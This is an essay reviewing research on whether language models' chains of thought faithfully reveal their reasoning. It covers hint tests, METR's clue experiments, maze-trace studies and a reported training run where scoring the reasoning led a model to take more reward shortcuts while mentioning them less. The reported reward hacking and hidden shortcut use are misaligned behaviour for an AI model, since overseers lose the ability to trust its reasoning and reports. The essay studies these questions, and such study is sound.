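In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests wrongly count chains that leave out the hint as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of these chains with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the tests, and 60% in one, so the models had been using those chains.

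They also put the chain written with the hint after a question that had no hint. Let x be the plain question, c the chain the model writes for it, c_h the chain it writes when it sees the hint, and p_h the probability of the hinted answer. The effect that passes through the chain is the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

In the planet example, this means removing the professor's hint but keeping the passage about Saturn's shape. For the professor hint, the effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The chains were therefore more than justifications for answers the models had already chosen.

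Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled up to 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. If n chains give the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, this chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor hint, the estimated chance that at least one of k chains mentions it reached nearly 90% for one model at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint was shaping the reasoning all along and that the model only sometimes had room to mention it. But the chance would also rise steeply if the model were faithful only one time in ten. If 10 of 100 chains mention the hint, the formula gives 10% for one chain and about 84% for sixteen.

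They reply that the score hardly rose for two other kinds of hint, which they would not expect if faithfulness varied at random. However, a hint that the chains almost never mention will give a low score at any k. Their automatic judge also found only 31% of mentions, though the dots test gave similar results when they kept only chains with none of the hint's words.

If a chain leaves out what readers need to know, it matters little to them whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful. The argument about Saturn's shape may have led to the answer, but readers cannot tell from it that the model would have chosen Jupiter without the professor.

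### Tasks that need written steps

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its chain of thought. Information that takes work to use should appear there more often. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this idea with three reasoning models and 131 clues of varying difficulty.

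METR chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten trials, and gave it a clue to the answer. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. One clue is an exchange of emails about a brainteaser. In the brainteaser, a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the second email, the answer to the mathematics problem is 4 more than the brainteaser's answer. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

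METR also tested which clues each model could solve without writing any steps. It examined 21,272 chains in which the model needed written steps to use the clue. Only three of these chains possibly left out both the model's working and any mention of the clue.

In a second test, OpenAI's o3 received the problem, the chain and the answer, but not the clue, and classified whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the chains that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the clue was simple enough to need no steps, it identified 99% of the chains that used it. A chain can therefore show that something else influenced the answer without showing what it was, perhaps because the answer appears without a proper derivation.

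The result of three cases in 21,272 depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, and adds 7 to reach 23. This passes the relaxed test because the model shows the whole calculation, even though it lies about where the calculation came from. Under the stricter test of whether the model mentions the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues.

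The models also had to use the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models rely on them. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

A detector with these error rates would give many false alarms if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 chains used a clue, it would flag about 99 of those 100 and about 376 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

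METR's results agree with those of Lanham and colleagues on one point: chains are most informative when the model cannot do the task without them. This is often true of long planning problems, because the model has to track the state after each move. But it gives more reason to trust the written calculations than the stated motives, since a model may need to write down where the blocks are but not why it preferred one move to another.

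### Traces from the wrong problem

If written steps help because of what they mean, training a model on irrelevant ones should remove the benefit. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells, a planning problem in which every step can be checked.

In the first version, the training text showed a search by a standard algorithm called A* before each path. A* repeatedly explores the cell n with the lowest value of

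$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is the number of moves from n to the goal if there were no walls. The trace lists each cell as the algorithm adds it to the list of places to explore and again when it has finished with it. A program can replay the trace and find any operation that breaks the rules.

In the second version, the researchers swapped the traces, so that each maze came with a correct path but the search from a different maze. This table shows how many new mazes the models solved:

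| Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The swapped traces helped about as much as the correct ones, although none of the traces this model wrote was a valid search of its maze. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that it matters more for the traces to be consistent than meaningful, because accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. The extra tokens may also have given the model room for useful computation, as filler tokens do for some models.

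Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid search. On mazes like those in its training, 97.7% of its correct paths followed a valid trace. For a model trained on another type of maze, 81.1% did. Reinforcement learning then raised that model's share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that followed a valid trace fell to 43.4%. Training that rewards only the final plan can therefore improve the plans while making the written searches valid less often.

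A trace fails the validity test if it contains a single illegal operation. If a trace has 400 operations and each has a 99.9% chance of being valid, the trace will pass only about 67% of the time. A trace that fails can therefore still be a mostly accurate record of a search.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to benefit from steps unrelated to the problem, but not that every model works this way. Lanham and colleagues could change a model's answer by inserting one wrong number into its steps, so the model was using the content of those steps.

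Some researchers go further and argue against reading the steps as ordinary English. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes them as storage that carries the state of a computation from one token to the next, whatever the words mean to a person. *Position* (2025) criticises attempts to explain a model's success by human-like patterns in its text, including Kim and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models do well because they shift between voices and perspectives. On this view, the word "Wait" alone is not evidence that the model has noticed a mistake. A change of approach after it is better evidence, because a reader can check whether the model tries something new.

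### How training affects disclosure

Reinforcement learning on final answers does not directly reward a model for describing its reasoning accurately. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found such training improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit hints to earn rewards, their chains of thought referred to this less than 2% of the time.

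Training that also scores the chain can make disclosure worse. Google described an example in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The company analysed a small training run in which the scoring could see the model's written reasoning, and tracked how the model took shortcuts. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

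| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the written reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The written reasoning made the model look better behaved while its solutions were getting worse. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, the number that the model took silently roughly quadrupled:

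$$\frac{1.26 \times 36.4}{11.2} \approx 4.1$$

The number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%. The model therefore still disclosed most of its shortcuts at the end of the run, but in fewer words.

In a similar run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the drop. This is one small comparison, but it gives developers a reason not to score a model's chain. It also makes a chain without suspicious remarks less reassuring if the model's chains were scored during training.

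### Reading a written plan

A reader can test a plan without knowing how the model arrived at it. GPT-4's six-step Blocksworld plan works however the model found it, and a plan with an illegal move fails even if the written steps are a faithful account of careful reasoning.

It is harder to tell from the plan how the model chose it. The model may have made its choice before writing a comparison with the rejected alternatives, and it may have considered alternatives that the plan doesn't mention.

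This matters most for everyday plans, which depend partly on the model's own judgement. Suppose a user mentions that a friend loves a certain hotel, and the model recommends it, saying it is close to the station. The user can look up the distance, but cannot tell from the explanation whether the friend's opinion determined the recommendation. A better test would be to ask again in new conversations without mentioning the friend. If the recommendation changes each time, the written reason was at best incomplete.
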